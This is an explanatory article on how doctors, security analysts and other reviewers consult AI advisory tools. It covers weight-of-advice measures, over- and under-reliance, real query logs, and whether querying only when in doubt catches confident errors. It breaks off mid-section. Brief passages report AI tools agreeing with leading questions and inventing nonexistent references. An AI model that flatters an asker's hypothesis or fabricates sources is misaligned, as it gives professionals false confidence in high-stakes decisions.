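# How professionals consult AI advisory tools in high-stakes reviews, and what their querying says about the quality of the review

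## What does it mean to consult an AI advisory tool, and how is the quality of a review measured?

An AI advisory tool is an AI system that gives information or a recommendation to the person responsible for a decision. The tool may be a chatbot built on a large language model, a calculator that turns a patient's record into a risk score, or a program that flags odd entries in a company's accounts. Doctors, auditors, engineers and security analysts use such tools to review cases, accounts, designs and code changes. The reviewer is the professional who carries out the review and makes the final judgement. A query is a single request from the reviewer to the tool.

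Suppose a general practitioner (GP) sees a 58-year-old man who has had loose stools and some tiredness for five weeks. She thinks irritable bowel syndrome is the most likely cause, but she cannot rule out bowel cancer, and she has to decide by the end of the appointment whether to refer him urgently. She may consult a chatbot before she has formed a view, after she has written down her own estimate, or not at all. If she consults it, she may enter only the symptoms, or add that his father had bowel cancer and that she suspects nothing serious. She may then adopt its answer, dismiss it, shift her estimate part of the way towards it, or order a test.

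Consulting an AI advisory tool involves four separate choices: whether to ask, when to ask, what information to enter and how to use the reply. A professional can make one of these choices badly and the others well. For example, a GP who asks at a sensible moment but doesn't mention that the patient's father had cancer gets advice that is sound for the details entered but may be wrong for the patient. Another GP might enter everything relevant and then ignore a correct warning.

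Reviewers differ most visibly in what prompts them to consult the tool. In reactive querying, the reviewer asks when a doubt, gap or surprise arises during the work. In planned querying, she asks at points fixed in advance, whether or not she is in doubt. For instance, a practice might require a query before every urgent referral. Unprompted advice appears without a query, such as a cancer alert that the software displays when a GP opens a patient's record. These are working distinctions that overlap in practice. A GP may happen to be in doubt when she reaches a fixed checkpoint, and an alert may lead her to ask a question.

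Researchers also use other terms and make other distinctions. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes optional from imposed advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a sequential procedure, in which people decide once alone and again with the advice, from a concurrent one, in which they receive the advice together with the case. A plainer name for the sequential procedure is judge-first, since the reviewer records her own judgement before she sees the tool's answer. In ask-first work, she sees the tool's answer before she commits to a judgement. The order matters because of anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later judgement. The anchor can be the tool's answer or, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, the reviewer's own first guess.

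### The judge-advisor set-up and the weight of advice

Much of the evidence on how people use an advisor's reply comes from the judge-advisor system, a laboratory procedure that the psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced in 1995. A participant, called the judge, estimates some quantity, sees an estimate from an advisor (a person, a group or an algorithm), and then gives a final estimate. Experiments with AI still follow these steps. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then predicted again.

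Where the estimates are numbers, researchers express the effect of the advice as a fraction, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the GP first puts her patient's cancer risk at 10 in 100, the tool returns 30, and she settles on 20, the weight is (20 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 10 and 1 if she had moved to 30. The weight is undefined when the tool's number matches her first estimate, because the divisor is then zero. Readers comparing papers should also check which way the fraction is written, because *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, prints it inverted, which would turn the 0.5 into a 2.

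Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved their answers 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) gave 157 British GPs twenty vignettes each, which are written cases that stand in for real ones. The GPs estimated how many of 100 such patients would have bowel cancer, saw the figure from QCancer, a statistical risk calculator and not a chatbot, and answered again. Those who wanted to keep their first answer had to retype it, so that they would not keep it just to save effort. On average, the GPs moved 54% of the way towards QCancer's figure (a mean weight of 0.54), further than people moved in any of the three conditions in the pooled data.

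That average describes few of the individual answers. The GPs kept their original estimate in 29% of answers, adopted the calculator's figure in 27%, and gave it a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 12%. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) warn of this problem in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. A person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever having compromised. Averaging was still the most common strategy in their own experiment, in which 89 students and online recruits judged the mix of blue and orange dots on a screen. But that task, with feedback after every trial, differs greatly from a referral decision, so the GP result is the better guide for clinicians.

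The weight also doesn't show whether the advice helped. The GP's move from 10 to 20 brought her closer to the patient's true risk if that risk is 25 in 100, but further from it if it is 12. A weight of 0.5 is a sensible target when judge and advisor are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The right weight is higher if the tool is much better than the judge, and lower if it is worse.

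The set-up also leaves out much of the GP's situation. In the usual experiment every judge receives the advice, so nobody decides whether to ask or what to ask. The advice is also a single number or label. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the surge of such AI experiments to around 2020 and notes that they typically used models that predict one label, which a person can accept or reject. A chatbot's reply may contain three diagnoses, a recommended test and a reason, and a GP can order the test without accepting everything else in the reply.

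### Right and wrong advice, accepted and rejected

Many reviews end in a choice between categories, such as whether to refer. The weight of advice measure is of little use for these reviews because, as *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) explains, it is meant for tasks where a person estimates a quantity. For choices, researchers sort each decision by whether the advice was right and whether the reviewer followed it.

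| | Reviewer accepts the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Both terms describe what a person did. Automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants, is one possible cause of over-reliance. But a GP can over-rely without any bias, by following a tool with an excellent record when it makes one of its rare mistakes. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, and people sometimes follow tools they distrust.

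When a question has only two possible answers, accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice both lead to a correct decision. With more than two, a professional can reject wrong advice and still make a wrong decision. The GP may rightly dismiss a suggestion of coeliac disease but then diagnose irritable bowel syndrome in a man who has cancer.

Whether a high acceptance rate is good depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a GP accepts the tool's answer in nine of ten yes-or-no cases. If the tool was right in all ten, she wrongly rejected one answer and got nine cases correct. If it was right in only six, she accepted at least three wrong answers and got at most seven cases correct. Her 90% acceptance rate is slightly too low for the first tool and much too high for the second. Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, a review of experiments on AI explanations, concludes from earlier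 work on automation that when the machine is far better than the person, following it every time may be best.

An acceptance rate that matches the tool's accuracy does not show that a review was good either. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a tool that is right in seven cases out of ten. A person who accepts every answer gets seven cases right, and one who rejects every answer gets three. A person who accepts exactly seven answers can get all ten cases right by rejecting the three wrong answers, or only four by accepting all three wrong answers and rejecting three correct ones.

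For this reason, the better experiments report results separately for right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but it did not make participants any better at catching errors. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within the range expected by chance.

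Agreement can also arise without influence. If the GP had already decided to refer and the tool then recommends referral, the record shows an accepted recommendation even though the tool changed nothing. Two measures, which Raees and Papangelis found in about half of the experiments they reviewed, account for this by using the judgement the person made before seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the advice, out of those where the person began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their original answer, out of those where the person began right and the advice was wrong. Neither can be calculated when the person consults the tool before making a judgement, or from a log of queries alone.

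Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection to the four-way table in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They argue that it conflates two failings, misjudging how good the tool is and being unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose that the GP and the tool disagree in ten cases, that the tool is right in eight, and that nothing in the notes shows which two it gets wrong. Her best policy is to follow the tool every time, yet those two cases would count as over-reliance in the table.

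Their alternative defines the reliance level as the probability that the person ends up with the tool's answer when the two disagree. Over-reliance means a level higher than that of an ideally rational person with the same information. They divide lost performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the tool at the wrong rate, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the tool alone would get 70 right and the GP alone 60, while an ideal reasoner who saw the case and both answers would get 80. Working together could therefore add at most ten correct decisions to the tool's 70. The GP with the tool gets 72, but she would have got 77 if she had followed it just as often on the best-chosen occasions. The reliance loss is the drop from 80 to 77, three tenths of the possible gain, and the discrimination loss is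 the drop from 77 to 72, half of the possible gain. Telling her to trust the tool more, or to trust it less, can reduce only the reliance loss.

This account is sounder but harder to apply, because the researcher must know both separate judgements and the truth in every case. Most experiments report the simpler count, and the terms over-reliance and under-reliance usually have their simpler meanings.

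### What counts as a good review

Reliance describes how a reviewer treats the tool. Review quality is how correct and complete the final judgement is, and a study needs some outside standard to measure it.

The most common standard is a reference answer that the researchers treat as correct before participants start. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured accuracy, the share of decisions that match the reference answer. Accuracy is easy to measure and understand, but it treats all mistakes alike. The median cancer risk in the GP vignettes was about 4 in 100. A doctor who never referred patients at that level of risk would be right about 96% of the time but would miss every cancer. False alarms and missed cases can both be serious. In Rogha's example, staff who screen reports of child abuse can put an innocent family through an investigation or leave a child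 in danger.

A reference answer is also limited by the information in the case. Pálfi and colleagues confined their vignettes to facts that QCancer can use, which made the doctors' estimates comparable with the calculator's but excluded anything else a GP might notice in person. Of the participants, 21 said they would have liked test results. After the GPs saw the calculator's figure, the average gap between their estimates and that figure fell from 16.5 percentage points to 6.4. This measures agreement with a well-validated calculator, which is not quite the same as being right about a patient. Raees and Papangelis note that there is often no fixed correct answer to compare with for much of what chatbots now produce, such as a management plan or a summary of risks.

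The usual way around that difficulty is blinded expert scoring, in which specialists grade the reviewer's written assessment without knowing whether the reviewer had access to a tool. They can credit sound reasoning and a sensible next step, which comparison with a reference answer does not measure. But graders disagree with one another and share their profession's blind spots, and they may give a long, well-organised answer a higher score than the decision deserves.

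Error counts suit reviews of work that can contain many separate errors, such as misstatements in a set of accounts, faults in a program or wrong doses on a drug chart. A count covers only the errors that somebody eventually found or that the researchers planted. It also needs a count of false alarms, because a reviewer could catch every error by flagging everything. Unless the researchers grade errors by severity, ten misspelt variable names count for more than one security flaw.

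Patient outcomes are the measure closest to the purpose of medicine, and the equivalents in other fields include a corrected account, a failed component or a break-in. Outcomes take time to appear and depend on more than the review itself. A cancer that the GP missed may take months to become apparent, and by then the patient's persistence, a second doctor or luck may have changed the result. Because even a careful decision can end badly, and a careless one can end well, a single outcome is weak evidence of the quality of a review, and comparing ways of consulting a tool requires large numbers of patients.

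## What do professionals ask AI tools during real work, and what prompts them to ask?

In judge-advisor experiments, everyone receives the advice, so evidence about when professionals ask and what they ask has to come from their ordinary work. Researchers have gathered it from query logs, interviews and observation of doctors on shift. A log records exactly what people typed, but it misses the many questions they never ask. *Comparison of a Novel Machine Learning–Based Clinical Query Platform* (Ejaz, Tsui et al., 2025) cites a 2014 review which estimated that clinicians have between 0.4 and 0.8 questions per patient and that about two thirds go unanswered. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients in a day would have 8 to 16 questions, and roughly 5 to 11 would go unanswered.

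### Security analysts and GPT-4

The most detailed log of reviewers' queries comes from a security operations centre, where analysts monitor clients' computer systems around the clock and decide which alerts indicate a real attack. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts had volunteered for the pilot and could use the model for any work task. They used it through a separate browser page, and it had no connection to the internet or the firm's systems. Company rules forbade them to enter confidential data. Three researchers labelled each query by its wording, subject and task. Their agreement on a shared sample ranged from 0.79 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

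The largest group of queries, 31%, concerned commands, the lines of computer instructions that appear in an alert and may have come from an intruder. Analysts typically pasted in the command and asked what it did. Another 22% asked GPT-4 to correct or reword text, such as incident descriptions, and 11% concerned code, scripts and search patterns. The rest covered many smaller topics, including malware, network traffic and email rules.

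Because some queries are editing requests, the number of queries doesn't show how many decisions an analyst used the tool for. One of the busier analysts used the model overwhelmingly to polish text, but a supervisor who saw only the totals might think this analyst consulted it on every difficult alert.

Most exchanges were short. Singh and colleagues report that 41% of interactions were single questions and that the rest formed 532 conversations. Of these, 57% had two queries, 75% had two or three, and only 11 had more than ten. Their counts of conversation lengths imply that the 41% is a share of queries, since the 532 conversations contain about 1,810 queries, which leaves nearly 1,280 asked on their own. Analysts therefore asked only one question on about 70% of the occasions when they used the tool.

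The most active analysts used the model in bursts, with a median gap of one to two hours between visits. Singh and colleagues interpret this as analysts consulting the model between the steps of an investigation. This looks like reactive querying, although we can't tell from the times alone whether a doubt prompted each visit.

A few analysts sent a large share of the queries. One sent about 600, between a sixth and a fifth of the total, ten others were moderate users, and the remaining 34 sent few. Traffic rose from fewer than ten queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 a day in early 2024, and 11 analysts drove most of that growth. Leaving out the ten heaviest users didn't change the two most common tasks, so the main finding about content doesn't depend on them, although the picture of steady, routine use does.

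Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries. They did so in 3% of the 950 questions about commands, and seven people made all of those verdict requests. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted evidence and context from the model and kept the decision for themselves.

The wording of the queries is good evidence for the first half of that conclusion. The second half is less secure, because GPT-4 often answered more than it was asked. When an analyst asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour, and many replies also described the risks and recommended next steps. An analyst could therefore get something close to a verdict without asking for one. Analysts also had little reason to ask, because GPT-4 had only one pasted line from the case. An analyst who understood this would be unlikely to ask it whether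 a client was under attack, so the log would look the same whether analysts wanted to keep control or were realistic about the tool's limits. The volunteers also knew that the firm was recording their queries.

The logs don't show what the analysts did after reading a reply. Singh and colleagues had no data on the speed of the investigations, the number of false alarms, or the accuracy of either GPT-4 or the analysts, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the queries led to better or faster decisions. Suppose GPT-4 described a harmful command as routine maintenance and the analyst closed the alert. The log would contain a short, sensible question and a fluent answer, just as it would if the command really had been routine.

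### What doctors ask

Logs from medicine are far larger, and at first they seem to contradict one another. In *Physician Use of Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2025) classified 106,942 queries from 989 physicians, most of them in China, who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a commercial website between August 2023 and April 2024. Medical research accounted for 60% of the queries, mainly editing, translation and data analysis. About a quarter were unrelated to health care, and only 12% fell under clinical practice.

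More than half of that 12% is basic medical science, such as the paper's example of a question about how iron metabolism relates to a form of cell death. Questions about clinical medicine, drugs and surgical techniques make up only 5.4% of the log. Physicians asked clinical questions more often on their phones (26% of queries) than on computers (11%). That would fit questions that arise beside a patient, though a device is only a rough guide to where someone is.

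In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published an analysis in the medical journal JAMA of a much larger log, from OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions. The analysis covers about 271 million questions from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog essay on the study. That is an average of about 285 questions per clinician. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that 51.9% of the questions concerned clinical decisions. Among physicians, a third of questions were about treatment and management, and fewer than one in seven were about diagnosis.

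The gap between 12% and 52% probably reflects differences in the tools more than in the doctors. The Chinese website offered general chatbots, which are equally useful for translating a paper and discussing a patient, while OpenEvidence specialises in clinical information. A doctor who drafts letters in one tool and looks up treatments in another would appear as a different kind of user in each log. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, suggests that this mixed use is common. More than 80% used AI professionally, and they used it most for documentation and summaries. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care.

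Diagnosis was the most common topic in another analysis, which covered millions of AI sessions on a medical reference tool. The physician executive Neha Pathak describes it on KevinMD, a website for doctors' commentary. Roughly 40% of the searches were for information about diagnoses and 18% were for overviews of conditions, followed by treatment, medication and dosing. But the article doesn't name the tool or define its categories. A search for information about a diagnosis could come from a doctor trying to identify a disease or from one who has identified it and wants to read up on it. The JAMA figures are the better guide to what clinicians ask, though three of that study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

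One consultation often serves several purposes. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a pilot study of an AI clinical assistant, participants kept diaries in which they could tick more than one purpose per entry. Across 90 entries, they ticked treatment advice 47 times, disease details and differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) 46 times, and medication details and diagnosis 36 times each. A log that gives each query a single label, as Qiu and colleagues' does, doesn't show this overlap. Some questions also fit none of these categories. On the model-comparison site behind *MedArena* (2026), about a third of clinicians' queries concerned treatment and guidelines, but clinicians also wanted help with communication, such as how to explain different kinds of headache to a patient. They were trying out models, though, and not necessarily treating anyone.

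If doctors ask these tools mainly about treatment, much of the research has tested the tools on other questions. The French-language commentary *OpenEvidence* (2026), from the medical AI site iamedicale, points out that most published evaluations concern diagnosis and examination-style questions, and argues that how reliably the tools choose a treatment or a dose is still largely unknown. The GP in the running example is unusual in asking what is wrong with her patient, since most doctors who open OpenEvidence want something else, often advice on what to do next.

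Physicians also ask many questions outside their own specialty. Nonalgorithmic reports that these made up between 35% and 88% of questions to OpenEvidence, depending on the specialty, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Emergency doctors treat heart attacks, fractures and poisonings, so a question about the heart may be formally outside their specialty but well within their experience. When the topic is unfamiliar, though, the doctor is poorly placed to notice a wrong answer.

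### One hospital before and after an AI search engine

A tool's log starts when the tool is introduced, so it can't show how people looked things up before. Ejaz and colleagues had a researcher follow doctors at Ysbyty Gwynedd, a 550-bed hospital in north Wales, and time every search. The researcher observed ten doctors over ten shifts in the winter of 2022–23, when they relied on the hospital intranet, Google and various apps. The researcher then observed ten doctors over ten more shifts in July 2023, after the hospital had introduced Medwise.ai, a search engine that used machine learning to find answers in local guidelines. Medwise.ai did not use a large language model, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots.

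The doctors made an average of 6.7 searches per shift before the change and 3.9 after it. The average search took 41 seconds before and 88 seconds after. That works out to about 4.6 minutes of searching per shift before and 5.7 minutes after, so total search time did not fall. The researchers found no significant difference in how often a search settled the question. Medication was the most common topic in both periods.

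The study cannot show whether searches fell because of the tool, perhaps because one good answer replaced two poor ones, or because the second group needed to search less. Each group had ten doctors, but the second had a median of 54 months' clinical experience against 23 in the first, and it was near the end of a rotation. Experienced people who know their ward would probably search less with or without a new tool. One participant said that doctors at that stage very rarely need to look things up, and another was surprised to have got through the day so far without reaching for the phone. Three of the study's seven authors worked for the company that makes Medwise.ai.

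### What prompts a question

People who query AI tools are the best source on why they do it. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 trainee GPs in south-west Germany between March and June 2026. Fifteen used AI at least several times a week, mostly ChatGPT and the AI features of Amboss, a medical reference service.

In clinical work, trainees most often consulted the tool about ambiguous cases, to get possible diagnoses. Fourteen of the 17 described it as a source of ideas. Often they already had a list of diagnoses and wanted to know what was missing. One trainee described the aim as getting ideas without giving up the decision: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

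Doctors also often asked because they needed a fact, especially about drugs, such as a dose, an alternative, or how two medicines compare. These questions require less detail about the patient than a diagnostic puzzle does, and a doctor can often check the answer against a standard reference in a minute or two.

Nine trainees used AI to confirm a judgement they had already formed, and the setting mattered as much as the case. A hospital trainee who feels unsure can phone a senior doctor, but in a GP practice there may be nobody free to ask, which one interviewee said made turning to AI more likely. Doctors who ask for this kind of confirmation doubt their own judgement, and may not lack any particular knowledge.

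The GP with the 58-year-old patient could be asking for any of these reasons. She might ask what else could cause five weeks of loose stools, which blood test to order, whether her list of three conditions is complete, or whether she is right to suspect irritable bowel syndrome. An unexpected answer to any of the first three questions gives her something to investigate. The last question encourages the tool to agree, which can make her more confident without making her more accurate. Nine of the trainees described this false sense of security, and one warned that a leading question tends to return the asker's own hypothesis.

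Career stage seems to affect how often people ask. Nonalgorithmic reports that, in the OpenEvidence data, physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform about two and a half times as much as their share of the workforce would predict. Qiu and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction: clinical questions made up 14.6% of queries from physicians aged 25 or under and 10.3% of those from physicians over 40. Younger doctors have more gaps in their knowledge, but they may also be more comfortable with the technology, and it isn't possible to tell from either log which explains the difference.

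Like the security analysts, 14 of the 17 trainees said the decision stayed with them, though a doctor would be expected to tell an interviewer that. Three admitted to cases in which an answer had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. Their precautions are more informative than these statements. Twelve compared answers with guidelines or other standard sources, and nine relied on their own medical knowledge to spot mistakes, which works only when they know enough to judge the answer. That safeguard is hard to rely on if, as in the OpenEvidence log, many questions come from outside the asker's field.

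### Why professionals don't ask

Time is the most obvious deterrent, although there is little evidence for it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that physicians asked so few clinical questions partly because typing a patient's full history into a chat takes too long, but they did not measure this. Searches timed in the Welsh study took a minute and a half, which is long enough to matter on a busy ward. Part of the delay may have come from an unfamiliar screen that the developers had designed for desktop computers but the doctors mostly used on their phones.

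Privacy rules affect both whether people ask and what they leave out. eSentire's ban on confidential data applied to every query. Qiu and colleagues suggest that physicians may also have asked few clinical questions because they were cautious about sharing patient information. They found sensitive information in only 2.7% of queries, mostly in text that physicians wanted edited. In the American Medical Association survey, 86% of physicians said that assurances about data privacy were important to their adopting AI, and 88% said the same of evidence that a tool is safe and effective.

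Rules of this kind don't always stop professionals from querying AI tools. Seven of the German trainees' practices had no AI system, and the trainees mostly used free applications on their own devices, so their queries would never appear in an employer's log.

Poor answers discourage some people from using AI tools. Dreher and colleagues report that 12 trainees had received invented or contradictory information, often references that did not exist. Two said that a loosely worded question could leave them less certain than before, and four complained that AI tended to suggest more possible diagnoses or more tests than the patient needed.

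However, bad experiences don't reliably stop people from using an AI tool. Of the 13 eSentire analysts who stopped within two months, Singh and colleagues could link only three cases to a possible breakdown, such as two wrong answers in a row or a refusal. Nine stopped without any sign of frustration. Two other analysts encountered apparent errors and kept using the tool for months.

Confidence in their own experience also keeps people from asking, and it can be well founded. The doctors in Wales who hardly searched at the end of their rotation had spent months learning where everything was. Four of the German trainees said they discarded AI's answer when it persistently contradicted what they knew, and someone who expects to do that has little reason to ask.

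Six of the trainees said they still took uncertain cases to colleagues or supervisors, and the interviewees generally trusted an experienced doctor's judgement more than a model's. If this is common, a log of AI queries will under-represent the hardest cases, because doctors take those to colleagues instead.

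## Does asking only when in doubt catch the errors that matter?

A log of AI queries also leaves out the cases the professional felt sure about. If the GP is certain that her 58-year-old patient has irritable bowel syndrome, she has no reason to open the chatbot, even if it would have suggested a test for bowel cancer. The main weakness of reactive querying is that a reviewer who asks only when unsure never submits the errors she makes with confidence. With planned querying, the GP would submit this patient's case anyway, but she would also have to submit many cases she had already judged correctly.

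### A worked example with 100 cases

In this invented example, a reviewer makes 100 yes-or-no decisions. She feels certain about 70, of which 7 are wrong, and doubtful about the other 30, of which 13 are wrong. The tool is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of hers.

If she asks only about the 30 doubtful cases and follows every answer, 3 errors remain among them. The 7 errors in the cases she felt sure about also remain, for a total of 10, half as many as she would have made alone.

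If she also asks about the other 70, the tool wrongly contradicts her in 6.3 of the 63 cases she got right and rightly contradicts her in 6.3 of the 7 she got wrong, so they disagree about 12.6 times. In the other 0.7 of those 7 cases, both are wrong and nothing alerts her. Her gain depends on how well she settles the disagreements.

| Way of consulting the tool | Queries | Errors in confident cases | Errors in doubtful cases | Total errors |
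|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Only when in doubt | 30 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Always, settling 75% of disagreements correctly | 100 | 3.9 | 3 | 6.9 |
| Always, settling 50% of disagreements correctly | 100 | 7 | 3 | 10 |

If she settles 50% of the disagreements correctly, the 70 extra queries gain nothing. The break-even point is 50% only because she and the tool are equally accurate on the cases where she is confident. If 2 of her 70 confident judgements were wrong, she would have to settle more than 79% of the disagreements correctly to gain anything, because she could reach 79% by ignoring the tool. Planned querying therefore helps reviewers least when their confidence is well founded.

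It also helps less if the tool and the reviewer make errors on the same cases. Suppose the tool still makes 7 errors in the 70 confident cases, but half of them coincide with hers. The two now disagree only 7 times, and if she settles 75% of those disagreements correctly, about 8.3 errors remain in all. If all 7 coincide, they never disagree, and 10 errors remain however well she judges. She is also falsely reassured, because the tool agreed with her on all 7 of those errors.

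The reviewer and the AI are likely to make some of the same errors, because a misleading case can mislead both if they read the same notes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people working alone on 122 low-confidence test items were right 43.5% of the time where the AI was also right, but only 19.3% of the time where it was wrong. If the errors were independent, the two figures would be about equal. The AI got only 46 of these items right, so the overlap may be different in routine work.

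### How well confidence tracks accuracy

The example assumes that confident judgements are wrong less often than doubtful ones but still contain about a third of all errors. A survey of 206 trainee anaesthetists, *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination* (2026), found nearly the same pattern. The trainees were wrong on 9.2% of the answers they gave with confidence and about 37% of the others, or about 6 confident errors and 13 doubtful ones per 100 answers. They were underconfident as a group, yet half of them made at least one confident error. But the questions mostly tested knowledge, and people may find it easier to judge how sure they are of a fact than of a decision about a patient.

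In pathology, a much larger share of errors were made with confidence. Evans, Kimani and colleagues (2024) analysed 16,187 diagnoses by 16 British pathologists in *What factors influence cellular pathologists' confidence in case reporting?* The pathologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 7. In 765 diagnoses, the pathologist differed from the agreed reference diagnosis in a way likely to change the patient's treatment. The pathologist had rated their confidence at 7 in 514 of these errors (67%).

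They gave scores of 1 to 3 to only 35 diagnoses, and the reported percentages imply that 15 of those were serious errors. If pathologists had consulted a tool only at that level of doubt, they would have submitted 15 of the 765 serious errors. Asking at any score below 7 would have covered 251, about a third. But most diagnoses received a 7, and fewer than one in 15 of these fully confident diagnoses contained a serious error, so checking them all would take a lot of work for each error found.

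Older research on physicians also found a weak link between confidence and correctness. *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) tested 216 medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and faculty physicians. Confidence matched correctness in 64% of cases for faculty and 63% for residents, according to *You think the diagnosis is correct*, an article on the study in the magazine Today's Hospitalist. Assigning confidence by coin toss would give 50%.

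Confidence seems to predict accuracy least well on hard cases, where help would be most useful. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, confidence accounted for 18% of the variation in interns' accuracy on easy cases and 2% on difficult ones. Feedback on earlier answers brought confidence closer to accuracy on easy cases but not on difficult ones. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025), which used seven cases, 70% of answers were correct on the easiest and 35% on the hardest, while average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 out of 10. In a 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues, discussed in CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, physicians got about 5% of the hardest cases right, yet their confidence was about 6 out of 10 and they mostly did not ask for more tests or consultations.

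Asking only when in doubt works only if doubt leads people to ask about the right cases. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* measured this almost directly by having internal medicine residents indicate when they wanted to consult further resources. They wanted to do so in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. If they had looked things up whenever they wanted to, they would have checked more than half of their correct diagnoses and left about a third of the wrong ones unchecked.

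A Swiss trial tested the effect of giving doctors AI output on every case, including those they were confident about. In *The potential benefit of artificial intelligence regarding clinical decision-making* (Keller, Rohner and Honigmann, 2024), 22 residents each assessed 20 wrist injuries and could order a CT scan or consult a senior doctor. The ten residents without AI were right in 92% of the cases they decided without a scan or a senior doctor, and their 8% error rate is close to the 10% in the worked example. The other twelve saw a fracture-detection model's output on every X-ray and were right in all the cases they decided without either. But the model made no mistakes on these X-rays, so the residents never had to settle a disagreement in which the AI was wrong. The AI group also had considerably more clinical experience, averaging 45 months against 25.

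Doubt is still worth acting on. In *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015), 47 residents diagnosed 16 written cases quickly and then reconsidered each one. The diagnoses they changed had initially scored an average of 0.64 out of 2, against 1.25 for those they kept, so the residents had some sense of where they had gone wrong. However, they changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses, and 420 of the 436 that were wrong or partly wrong stayed that way. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), participants were more confident about the ear condition they diagnosed more accurately, and the most experienced doctors were both the most confident and the most accurate.

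### What using AI does to confidence

Asking only when in doubt also requires that people still feel doubt once they have the tool. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the option of consulting an AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, although participants could still decline to answer. Advice nearly doubled their reported confidence, and still raised it strongly when they earned money for accuracy.

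Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied both the decision to ask and what followed. In February and March 2024, 200 American adults planned four events each and could request a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance. They requested it for 81% of events, and less often when they felt confident in their own planning. Plans by people who took the advice included 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for those who declined it. But the researchers had removed one key step from each AI plan. People who took the advice included the missing step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for those who declined it.

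The people who declined may have been better planners, so that comparison doesn't prove that the advice caused the omission. The evidence that advice affects confidence is stronger, because a second experiment with 300 people randomly chose who received it. Receiving advice raised people's confidence in themselves and in the AI. A reviewer who feels surer after one reply is less likely to ask a second question or open a guideline.

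The added confidence may be partly deserved. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI improved people's scores by about 3 points, while they overestimated their performance by about 4. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which students' confidence rose from 5.2 to 7 after they used a language model. Their top five suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 91% of cases, compared with 47% in the control group. A rise in confidence is therefore not enough to tell whether a reviewer has become overconfident.

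### Second opinions, always shown or on request

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments that bear on whether people ask at the right moments. Online workers judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. They always saw an AI model's prediction, which was right on 15 of the 20. The experiments varied a second opinion, usually another online worker's answer, so they concern checking an AI's advice rather than consulting an AI in the first place.

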